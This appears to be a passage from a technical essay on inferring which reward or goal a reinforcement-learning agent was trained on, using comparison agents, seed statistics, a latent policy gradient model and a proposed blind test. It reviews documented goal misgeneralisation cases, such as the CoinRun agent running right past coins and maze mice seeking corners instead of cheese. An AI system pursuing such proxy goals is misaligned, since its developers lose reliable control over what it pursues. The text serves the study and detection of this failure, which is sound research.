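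An investigator who checked only the most probable rewards would miss a true reward that had been rejected because the shared agent learned it badly. The investigator should therefore also check some rejected rewards, chosen at random. But if the shared agent is wrong on a tenth of the range, ten random checks have a 35 per cent chance of missing every error. Bringing that below 5 per cent takes 29 checks, or 145 runs with five seeds each. For a single parameter, this is more than BOLFI would have used without a shared agent. The checks are more worthwhile with four parameters, where Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used 600 runs, although errors confined to a small part of the range remain easy to miss.

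A shared agent that passes every check is only as good as the dedicated runs. If the investigator cannot reproduce the target's training pipeline, those runs still have the simulator error.

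## Random seeds and unfinished training

Agents trained on the same reward with the same settings can finish with different skills, and sometimes with different goals. An agent's training can also stop before it has learned the behavior its reward favors. In either case, the agent may behave differently from the target policy for reasons unrelated to the candidate reward, and the investigator may wrongly reject that candidate.

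### Variation in returns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah to run, repeating the training ten times and changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). An investigator who trained five agents on each of two identical rewards could mistake a gap like this for an effect of the reward. Five runs was typical at the time, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and found that reliable median scores took about 50 to 100 runs.

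Newer algorithms' returns still vary a lot between seeds. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained six algorithms with 100 seeds per task. The table shows the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of return near the end of training, as a share of each task's full range.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Training steps | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
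| PPO | 21 simulated control tasks | 10 million | 33% |
| SAC | same | 1 million | 25% |
| TD-MPC | same | 500,000 | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | same | 500,000 | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 50 million | 24% |
| Rainbow | same | 50 million | 21% |

For networks that learned to classify images, the spread was at most 5 per cent. The returns of reinforcement-learning agents often didn't follow a bell curve. When PPO agents had to swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the runs failed and the rest formed a separate cluster at higher returns. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes a similar split among 50 Q-learning agents in a simulated genetic therapy, 16 of which completed a key sequence at most 15 per cent of the time.

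Some failed agents seem to be pursuing a different goal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that should have learned to walk to a goal beside a cliff, but a few learned to jump off immediately every time. An investigator who saw only one of these agents might conclude that its developers had rewarded it for jumping.

Seeds matter less in some settings. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), agents learned to reach goals from fixed sets of recorded data. Depending on the environment, the variance in success rate between seeds averaged 0.0025 to 0.0043, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points.

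Most outside investigators will not have the target's seed, but a developer who recorded it may be able to avoid seed noise. With the training software in *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds varied by about 7 per cent. With software this repeatable, the developer could rerun the target's training on each candidate reward, using the recorded seed, and see which reward reproduces the target's weights exactly.

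### The same reward and different goals

Agents with similar returns in training can behave differently outside training. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists results for agents that learned to reach various goals in an 8-by-8 environment. Two of them succeeded in 36 and 37 per cent of training episodes overall, and both reached 48 per cent towards the end. When evaluated, one succeeded 64 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent.

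*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports the best evidence on goals, from over 1,000 agents trained in small mazes. In the main experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the seed, which changed the initial weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes containing two other objects and recorded which one it reached first. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill.

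Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Depending on the seed, an investigator who had trained only one agent might have concluded that this reward teaches agents to seek lines or to seek yellow things.

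Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how the agents see colour. Yellow pixels have high values in the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will pursue a green line, which looks like a preference for lines over yellow objects. To test this, they trained another 100 agents against a black background. The strength of each agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel is probably not the whole explanation.

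Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The mazes were simple, and more varied training might reduce such differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each of their maze agents with a single seed, so their results cannot show how common this variation is in their environment.

Policies that behave identically may still differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions but relied on different input features. A comparison agent that matches the target in every probe environment might therefore act differently from the target in a new one.

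*Why2Speak* (2026) compares the effect of the seed with that of the reward, using three agents trained on a reward for accuracy and three trained on a reward for faithful reasoning. On one behavioural measure, the accuracy agents scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness agents scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but the accuracy agents differ from one another by up to 0.18. If three seeds are enough to estimate the variation reasonably well, the formula for comparing candidates by their averages gives a requirement of about 12 seeds per reward.

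### How seed noise affects the inference

Seed noise weakens the evidence by spreading out the discrepancies. Suppose agents trained on the right reward have an average discrepancy of 0.30 from the target, agents trained on a wrong reward average 0.50, and the tolerance is 0.35. If the discrepancies in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 84 per cent of the first group and 0.13 per cent of the second fall within the tolerance, so the odds are about 620 to 1 in favour of the right reward. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the shares are 63 and 16 per cent, and the odds fall to 4 to 1.

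If some runs fail, comparing average discrepancies can favour the wrong reward. Suppose 30 per cent of runs on the right reward fail and have a discrepancy of 0.9, the rest have a discrepancy of 0.1, and every run on the wrong reward has a discrepancy of 0.3. The right reward's average is 0.34, so the wrong reward appears to fit better. Counting the runs within a tolerance of 0.15 identifies the right reward, because 70 per cent of its runs qualify and none on the wrong reward do. BOLFI is vulnerable to this error because it fits a curve to the average discrepancy. Fitting the median would avoid the error as long as fewer than half the runs fail.

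Like the unusual fifth "coin" seed in the earlier example, failed runs are evidence about the training reward but not about what a competent target pursues now. If 30 per cent of runs fail on one candidate and 5 per cent on another, the evidence favours the harder reward by 6 to 1 when the target failed in the same way, and slightly favours the easier one, by 0.95 to 0.70, when it succeeded.

### How many seeds to train

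If an outcome occurs in a fraction $q$ of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in $K$ runs is $1-(1-q)^K$. To see it with probability $c$, the investigator therefore needs

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| How often the outcome occurs | Seeds for 90% probability | Seeds for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs in 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 run in 10 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 run in 20 | 45 | 59 |
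| 1 run in 500 | 1,151 | 1,497 |

An outcome that occurs in one run in ten has a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five seeds, and a 65 per cent chance in ten. The table gives the number of seeds per candidate, so testing three candidates with 29 seeds each takes 87 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze needed about 40 minutes of GPU time per run, so 29 runs would take about 19 hours. In the original maze, at 40 hours per run, they would take 1,160 hours.

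Fewer seeds are enough to estimate an average. *CRAX* (2026), which trained agents in eight environments, found that the confidence interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. It concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. But a few runs can agree by chance, and in two of the environments the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. A precise average can also hide a rare outcome that matches the target.

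Seeing an outcome once does not show how often it occurs. If the true rate is one in ten, 29 runs will usually contain between one and six examples, giving an estimated rate between 3 and 21 per cent. Zero examples are a worse problem, because the candidate's posterior probability is then exactly zero. A simple correction is to add one imaginary match and one imaginary miss to each candidate's count. If none of ten "coin" agents and eight of ten "right-hand end" agents match the target, the estimated match rates become 1/12 and 9/12, and with equal priors "coin" has a posterior probability of 10 per cent.

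### Half-trained agents

More seeds will not help if every agent has had too little training. In a hypothetical example, each probe level contains a coin and a gem, and the investigator records which one each agent reaches first. The target's developers trained it to reach coins. The candidate rewards are "coin" and "either object".

| Policy | Coin first | Gem first | Neither | Total variation distance from target |
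|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 10% | 5% | |
| "Coin", half-trained | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.40 |
| "Coin", fully trained | 88% | 8% | 4% | 0.03 |
| "Either object", fully trained | 50% | 47% | 3% | 0.37 |

The half-trained "coin" agent is further from the target policy than the "either object" agent, although it is being trained on the right reward. Leaving out episodes in which an agent reaches neither object would correct this. In the remaining episodes, the half-trained agent takes the coin 82 per cent of the time, the target policy 89 per cent, and the "either object" agent 52 per cent.

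This correction works only if further training makes the agent more skilled without changing its preferences, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found some evidence that training can change them. They trained simulated mice to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze or on a dish. With standard training on random levels, the mice learned to seek the cheese itself only if it was somewhere else in enough of the levels, about 10 per cent in the corner experiment and 1 per cent in the dish experiment. With much longer training, the mice in the dish experiment needed a slightly smaller share of such levels. A comparison agent whose training stops early might therefore head for the dish, even though longer training on the same reward would have taught it to seek the cheese.

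### Three ways to allow for training length

**Matching compute** means training every comparison agent for as long as the target. This is the best choice for inferring the training reward when the training length is known, because a target trained on a slow-to-learn reward would also have been only partly trained. But outsiders may not know how long the developers trained the target. Stopping a longer run at the right step may not reproduce the target's training, because many training programs lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length. For inferring the current goal, the comparison agents train in more varied levels, so the same amount of training may leave them less skilled than the target.

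**Matching return** means stopping each agent when it performs as well as the target. The difficulty is that returns under different rewards are not on one scale. If one reward pays 10 for a coin and another subtracts 0.1 for every step, returns of 8 and −6 do not show which agent has learned more. The investigator could rescale each return between that of a random policy and that of the best possible one,

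$$\frac{V^R(\pi)-V^R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{V^R(\pi_{\text{best}})-V^R(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

but usually doesn't know the best possible return. Tanaka and Mahmood had a similar problem with some of their control tasks and used the lowest and highest returns seen in their own experiments as limits. With limits set this way, one unusually good run lowers every other agent's score. Equal scores may also describe different levels of skill. One agent might score 0.5 because it misses half the coins, and another because it always reaches the exit but slowly.

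Another option is to measure the target's return under each candidate reward and stop training each comparison agent when it matches that return. This keeps each comparison on a single scale, but it stops agents trained on wrong rewards too early. In the example above, the target reaches the gem first in 10 per cent of levels, so a "gem" agent would stop training once it did the same, when it had barely learned to move around the maze. Any return threshold also excludes runs that never reach it, so the remaining seeds are no longer a fair sample.

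**Inferring the training length** treats the number of training steps $T$ as another unknown. The investigator compares agents from several lengths and averages over them:

$$P(R\mid D)\propto p(R)\sum_T p(T\mid R)\,P(D\mid R,T).$$

This takes little extra training if the investigator saves checkpoints, since each run then provides an agent for every length. The checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the investigator still needs as many seeds. Suppose these shares of agents fall within the tolerance:

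| Training completed | "Coin" | "Either object" |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With equal priors on the two rewards and the three training lengths, "coin" has a posterior probability of 0.64. This would rise to 0.80 if the investigator knew that the target had finished training, and fall to 0.33 if they compared only half-trained agents. Averaging over the lengths avoids the worst error but gives weaker evidence for "coin" than knowing the true length.

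This remedy fails when the target has little skill. Agents that have barely begun to learn behave much the same under every reward, so every candidate fits at some short training length and the posterior stays close to the prior. The method may also infer short training when the lack of skill has another cause, such as a small network.

It is usually best to match compute when the training length is known, and to infer the length from checkpoints when it isn't. None of the studies of repeated training described above tested whether these remedies help infer goals. One could test them on stand-in targets trained for different lengths of time.

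### Telling a failed run from a wrong reward

Researchers face a similar problem when they test rewards that a network has learned. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that when an agent trained on such a reward does badly, it is often unclear whether the reward is wrong or the training failed.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. One agent, the sampler, supplied the clips and trained while the reward was being learned. The researchers then froze the reward, trained a new agent (the relearner) on it from scratch, and scored the relearner on the true reward. For a simulated cheetah, they learned ten rewards for each amount of sampler training and trained five relearners on each reward.

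Giving the sampler more training improved its own performance but made the relearners worse. Repeating the retraining helps show why. If one relearner in five does badly on a reward, the run was probably unlucky, but if all five do badly, the reward is the likelier cause. Even then, the reward does not necessarily favour the wrong behaviour. It could score good running correctly and still be almost impossible to learn from. McKinney and colleagues suspect that most of the clips came from skilled behaviour, which left the reward a poor guide for an untrained agent.

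Their gridworld experiment removes this uncertainty by calculating a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward, so no training run can fail. The grid has an inside room, where the agent earns reward, and an outside room. With a single reward network, some of the calculated policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The learned rewards must have caused these failures. The samplers had rarely visited the outside room, so the networks sometimes gave falsely high rewards there. Averaging five reward networks lowered these false rewards, and every calculated policy then did at least as well as its sampler.

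Most environments are too large for this calculation, but a simpler check is to score the target and the comparison agents on the reward that the comparison agents trained on. If the target earns more of that reward, the comparison agents have not learned it well enough, and their poor match is weak evidence against the candidate. In the coin and gem example, the target reaches the coin first in 85 per cent of levels and the half-trained "coin" agent in only 45 per cent, so that agent needs more training. The "either object" agent reaches one of the objects in 97 per cent of levels, compared with the target's 95 per cent. It has learned its reward well, so its discrepancy of 0.37 counts against that candidate. The check avoids the problem of scale because it only compares returns under the same reward.

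An agent can also perform well when trained on an incorrect reward. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict reward in a gridworld where the agent had to reach a coloured block. The agent hides the block when it stands on it, and the network predicted reward from whether any block was visible rather than whether the agent was on one. With two blocks in the grid, the network's rewards were badly wrong, but agents trained on them earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the correct reward. They suggest that the two rewards would lead to different behaviour in an environment where touching a certain object removes all the blocks. An agent trained there on the learned reward would go to that object and never reach a block.

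## Agents with known training histories

Two agents trained on the same reward can learn different goals even if only their random seeds differ. The network, the training settings and the order of training stages may also affect the goal, and an investigator can rarely copy all of these exactly. Researchers have measured some of these effects in agents they trained themselves. They have also documented agents that learned the wrong goal, which could serve as test cases for the method.

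### Brown and Young's maze agents

Brown and Young used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train 298 agents in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black.

In mazes that contained nothing besides the goal, 12 agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. The other 190 of the 298 agents came from pipelines in which the maze could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

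The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added green and two new shapes, which had never been goals, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 in total. Training had never rewarded an agent for choosing one object over another in this way, so its choices might have been erratic.

Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score $s$ and assuming that an agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ with probability

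$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores would fit its preferences. No reward for reaching objects would explain its behaviour either, and the best-matching candidate reward would be little evidence of its goal. The researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The predicted rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average, so the scores summarise the preferences well but not exactly.

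### Shape, colour and earlier goals

An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the single-stage agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

First-stage goals persisted after the second stage. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred both blue objects and diamonds, though neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. Brown and Young checked whether this effect was general by comparing agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents whose first goal had another feature in its place. The first group valued the given feature much more.

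When two successive training goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the goals had no feature in common.

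Each agent had only one seed, so luck could explain part of any single agent's preferences. Luck probably has little effect on the averages over many pipelines. All the agents also had the same network design.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

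A list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers and $S$ is the saliency matrix. This matrix determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

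$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

To simulate a training stage with goal $g$ and no distractor, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent on $P + \tau h(P)$, where $P = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$ is the probability of reaching the goal and $h(P)$ is its entropy, which is highest when $P$ is one half. The goal's value would keep growing without the entropy term, which makes it settle at $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of 1.43 and a predicted 81 per cent chance of being reached.

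Every gradient step moves $w$ in the same direction, $S^{\top}\phi_g$. If training runs to convergence, the result is

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g.$$

Geometrically, this projects $w$ onto the plane where the goal has the required value. A second stage projects $w'$ onto the second goal's plane. This changes $w'$ only as much as the new goal requires, so earlier values can remain.

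The table applies this formula to Brown and Young's fitted matrix. For simplicity, all values start at zero instead of the slightly negative starting point they fitted. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
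| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The second row shows persistence, since blue and diamond keep most of the value they gained in the first stage. In the third row, red is worth 0.80 after the first stage and a cross is worth −0.20. The red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.60 and needs only another 0.83, which the two features share. This resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

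The saliency matrix has 55 adjustable entries. With $\tau$ and the starting value, that makes 57 hyperparameters, which are the same for all 298 agents.

### Comparison with simpler models

Brown and Young compared their model with four variants and a uniform guess. The scores are the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. For the first column, they fitted each model on three quarters of the pipelines and tested it on the rest. For the second, they fitted each model on single-stage agents only and tested it on two-stage agents.

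| Model | Held-out pipelines | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Trains on both goals at once, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for combinations of features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Uniform guess | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage worsens the results most. Ignoring the order worsens them by only 0.002 on held-out pipelines, which is less than the standard error of about 0.003. An investigator who knows all the goals a target policy was trained on, but not their order, is therefore much better off than one who knows only the last goal. The order may still matter a lot for particular pairs of goals, as the last two rows of the previous table show.

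On the full data, the model scored 0.151, worse than the 0.092 from fitting a separate score for every object and agent. Some of the gap comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, because fitting separate feature values for each agent, which keeps that assumption, still gave 0.125. Random seeds may account for some of the rest, but one agent per pipeline is too few to tell how much.

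### Running the model backwards

Brown and Young use their model to predict behaviour from training. An investigator could also run it in the other direction, as a cheap simulator. For a candidate pipeline $\Omega$ and observed choices $o_1, o_2, \dots$, the posterior would be

$$P(\Omega \mid o_1,o_2,\dots) \propto p(\Omega)\prod_j P_\Omega(o_j),$$

where $P_\Omega(o_j)$ is the model's predicted probability of each choice. Each candidate would need only a short calculation with ten numbers instead of millions of training steps.

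The main risk is overconfidence. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a target was trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, or in the reverse order. With the values in the table, the model predicts that an agent trained in the first order chooses a blue cross over a blue diamond 44 per cent of the time, and one trained in the second order 60 per cent of the time. If the target chooses the cross in 47 of 100 episodes, the formula gives odds of 26 to 1 in favour of the first order.

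However, the model's predictions for such choices were off by 13 percentage points on average. The target's rate is 3 points from one prediction and 13 from the other, so an error of either size would be unsurprising. If the errors are normally distributed with that average size, the odds fall to less than 1.5 to 1. Testing more pairs would help, but less than it might seem, because one wrong entry in the saliency matrix can affect every pair that involves the corresponding feature.

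The model would be more useful for narrowing down the candidates before training any comparison agents. With 12 possible goals, there are 144 two-stage sequences. An investigator could fit the model to agents trained on single goals, use it to rank all the sequences, and then train agents on only the top few. Brown and Young's second test partly supports this plan, because a model fitted only on single-stage agents had about half the error of a uniform guess on two-stage agents. They did not test longer sequences, and the fitted matrix may not work for another network or another way of drawing the objects.

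### A different network or different inputs

Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape, but an earlier maze agent mostly followed colour. Langosco and colleagues trained that agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests. Brown and Young's network has three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), whereas Langosco and colleagues used a deeper design called IMPALA.

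The images also differ, so the network may not be responsible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the earlier maze, shrinking the picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Yellow also shares a colour channel with red, while Brown and Young's colours, apart from black, each had their own channel. An experiment that changed only the network would show whether it was responsible, but none of these researchers ran one.

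The evidence that the input matters is clearer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents treated red and green lines very differently when the backgrounds were textured. When the researchers trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, with the same network and reward, the results for the two colours were much more alike.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar effect with the simulated mouse whose cheese usually lies on a dish. The mouse observes a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, one grid showed the cheese and six identical grids showed the dish. The repetition added no information but made the mouse much more likely to learn to seek the dish. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust against this, even when the cheese and dish were apart in only a few training levels.

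An invented example shows how this kind of mismatch could mislead an investigator. The target was trained on "yellow line" but chooses a yellow gem over a red line in 18 of 20 tests. The investigator's network relies more on shape than the target's does, so comparison agents trained on "yellow line" choose the gem only 30 per cent of the time, while those trained on "yellow gem" choose it 95 per cent of the time. The odds are then about five million to one in favour of "yellow gem", the wrong reward, and running more seeds would only make the investigator more confident in it.

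The remedy is to train comparison agents with several plausible designs $a$ and average over them:

$$P(D\mid R)=\sum_a p(a)\,P(D\mid R,a).$$

Suppose a second design relies more on colour, and its "yellow line" agents choose the gem 85 per cent of the time. If the two designs are weighted equally and "yellow gem" agents choose the gem 95 per cent of the time under both, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. The investigator still does not know the answer but is no longer falsely confident in the wrong one. Adding a design helps in this way only if the list then includes one that behaves like the target's.

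### Different training settings and methods

There is less evidence about ordinary hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the discount factor. Brown and Young used the same settings for every agent, with a discount factor of 0.95. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 0.999 and also kept most of their settings fixed. Neither study can therefore show how these settings affect the goal an agent learns.

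The discount factor could change which object an agent takes, even if the reward stays the same. Suppose a coin worth 2 is twenty steps away and a gem worth 1 is five steps away, and the episode ends at the first object. At a discount factor of 0.95, the coin is worth $2\times0.95^{20}=0.72$ and the gem 0.77, so the best policy takes the gem. At 0.999, the coin is worth 1.96 and the gem 0.995, so the best policy takes the coin. Comparison agents trained with the wrong discount factor could therefore make the correct reward appear incorrect. Placing the objects at equal distances in the probe levels would avoid this particular problem.

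The training method can change the goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with methods that choose levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's actual return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods give it more of those levels until it learns to look for the cheese.

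In the mazes where the cheese usually lay in the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to seek the cheese once 1 per cent of the levels placed it elsewhere, whereas ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The strongest combination succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it required the best possible return for each level as an input. Two developers using the same reward, network and level generator could therefore produce mice with different goals, one seeking cheese and the other seeking corners, if their training methods differed.

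Details within a training method can also affect which goal an agent learns. One regret-based method makes random edits to levels that are difficult for the mouse. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls but not the cheese. When the edits could move the cheese, the mouse learned to seek it, even though the original level generator always put the cheese in the corner. An investigator who copied the generator but not this editing rule might train comparison agents that head for the corner, and wrongly conclude that the target's reward was not for cheese.

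Training for longer had a smaller effect. When fewer than one level in a thousand had the cheese away from the dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

An investigator with a limited budget should therefore first copy the target's inputs and its way of choosing levels, because both have changed the goal in experiments. The next priority is to include every earlier training stage, though their order usually matters less. The network should also match if possible, since its effect on goals is still unknown.

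### Known cases of goal misgeneralisation

Agents known to have learned the wrong goal would make good test targets. The early examples come from Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent and also a mouse that had to reach cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. Another agent received a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys, but in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

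Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt these ideas in simpler gridworlds. To check that a mouse had learned the wrong goal rather than lost its skill, they also scored it on the suspected proxy, such as reaching the corner. Proxy returns rose where returns for the true goal fell. For each case, the table gives the share of training levels that had to distinguish the two goals before ordinary training taught the right one.

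| Environment | Reward for | Goal learned instead | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin | moving right | 2% brought a large improvement |
| Cheese in the corner | the cheese | the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | the cheese | the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | opening chests | collecting keys | about 10% |

The separation does not always have to be complete. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents then found coins anywhere. In the corner maze, Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

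In some of these cases, the method should easily identify the unintended goal that the agent learned. In CoinRun, a few probe levels would probably be enough if reaching the right-hand end is one of the candidate rewards. It is harder to determine exactly what the agent is pursuing. To test whether their agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

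An investigator could misidentify the target's goal even if the candidates included both moving right and touching the wall. In ordinary levels, the wall is always at the far right, so comparison agents trained to touch it might also learn to move right and would then run through a permeable wall. They would match the target's behavior without seeking walls. To prevent this, the investigator would have to train them in levels with permeable walls in various places, where running past the wall reduces their reward.

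The same agent shows that methods relying on value estimates can mislead. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic that estimates future return. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference. An investigator who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the policy kept going past that point.

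The keys example suits a range of candidates better than a short list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a proxy reward that gives $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, so an investigator could search over $\eta$ as over any other reward weight. But this family would not explain why the original agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The investigator would therefore also need a way to notice a missing candidate.

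Some policies have no single goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. As the share of useful training levels rose, the mice found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in certain ones. If a mouse finds nearby cheese and otherwise goes to the corner, whether probes favour "cheese" or "corner" will depend on how far the cheese is from the start. The investigator should therefore spread the cheese over the whole maze and report the results by position.

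### A blind test

Langosco and colleagues proposed "move right" as a goal after they had designed the levels and seen the agent run past coins. This is a sensible way to explain a known agent, but it gives little evidence of how well an investigator would do with an unknown one. Anyone who now tests the method on CoinRun will include "right-hand end" among the candidate goals and know where to place the coin to separate the two goals.

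A fair test needs two teams, one that trains the targets and another that infers their goals. It could work as follows:

1. The first team publishes a list of rewards, such as "cheese", "corner", "dish" and "either object". For each target, it draws one at random. It also varies how often the training levels separate that reward from the others, so that some targets misgeneralise and others do not.
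2. Before it sees any targets, the second team fixes its prior, probe levels, discrepancy, tolerance and number of seeds.
3. The first team measures what each finished target pursues, using a separate large set of levels. It calls a goal clear if the target earns at least 80 per cent of the best possible return for one reward and much less for the others. It labels the rest as mixed.
4. The second team receives the targets without labels. For each one, it gives a probability for every possible training reward and, separately, for every possible current goal.
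5. The teams compare these probabilities with the recorded answers.

The third step is necessary because the target may pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. This step has to use different levels from the second team's probes. Otherwise, a quirk of one set of levels could make the method look right when it is wrong.

The score should penalise false confidence. One suitable rule is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer and lower scores are better. With four candidates, giving each a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39. A method that picks the right candidate 70 per cent of the time but always gives its top candidate a probability of 0.9 scores 1.09 if it splits the rest evenly. Giving the same top candidates a probability of 0.7 would score 0.94. The teams should also score a simple formula such as Boltzmann-rational IRL on the same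 targets, to see whether retraining is worth the extra computation.

To measure the effect of simulator error, the first team should train five groups of targets. One group would use the same pipeline as the comparison agents, and the other four would each differ from it in one way: a different network, a different input encoding, a different way of choosing levels, or an extra training stage at the start. The second team would not know which group a target came from. With fifty targets per group, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent would be about 2.6 times its standard error, which is enough to detect it. With twenty per group, it would be only 1.6 times.

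This is feasible in a gridworld. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes, an ordinary run took about 40 minutes on one GPU, and a regret-based run about 80. If an extra training stage also doubles the time, the 250 targets would take about 233 GPU-hours. Training twenty comparison agents for each of four candidate rewards, once on the target's kind of levels and once on varied levels, would add 107. The total of 340 GPU-hours is less than a third of the 1,200 used for that paper's main experiments. All the targets would share the same comparison agents, so one unlucky batch could affect many results, and the analysis would be worth repeating with different subsets of the agents.

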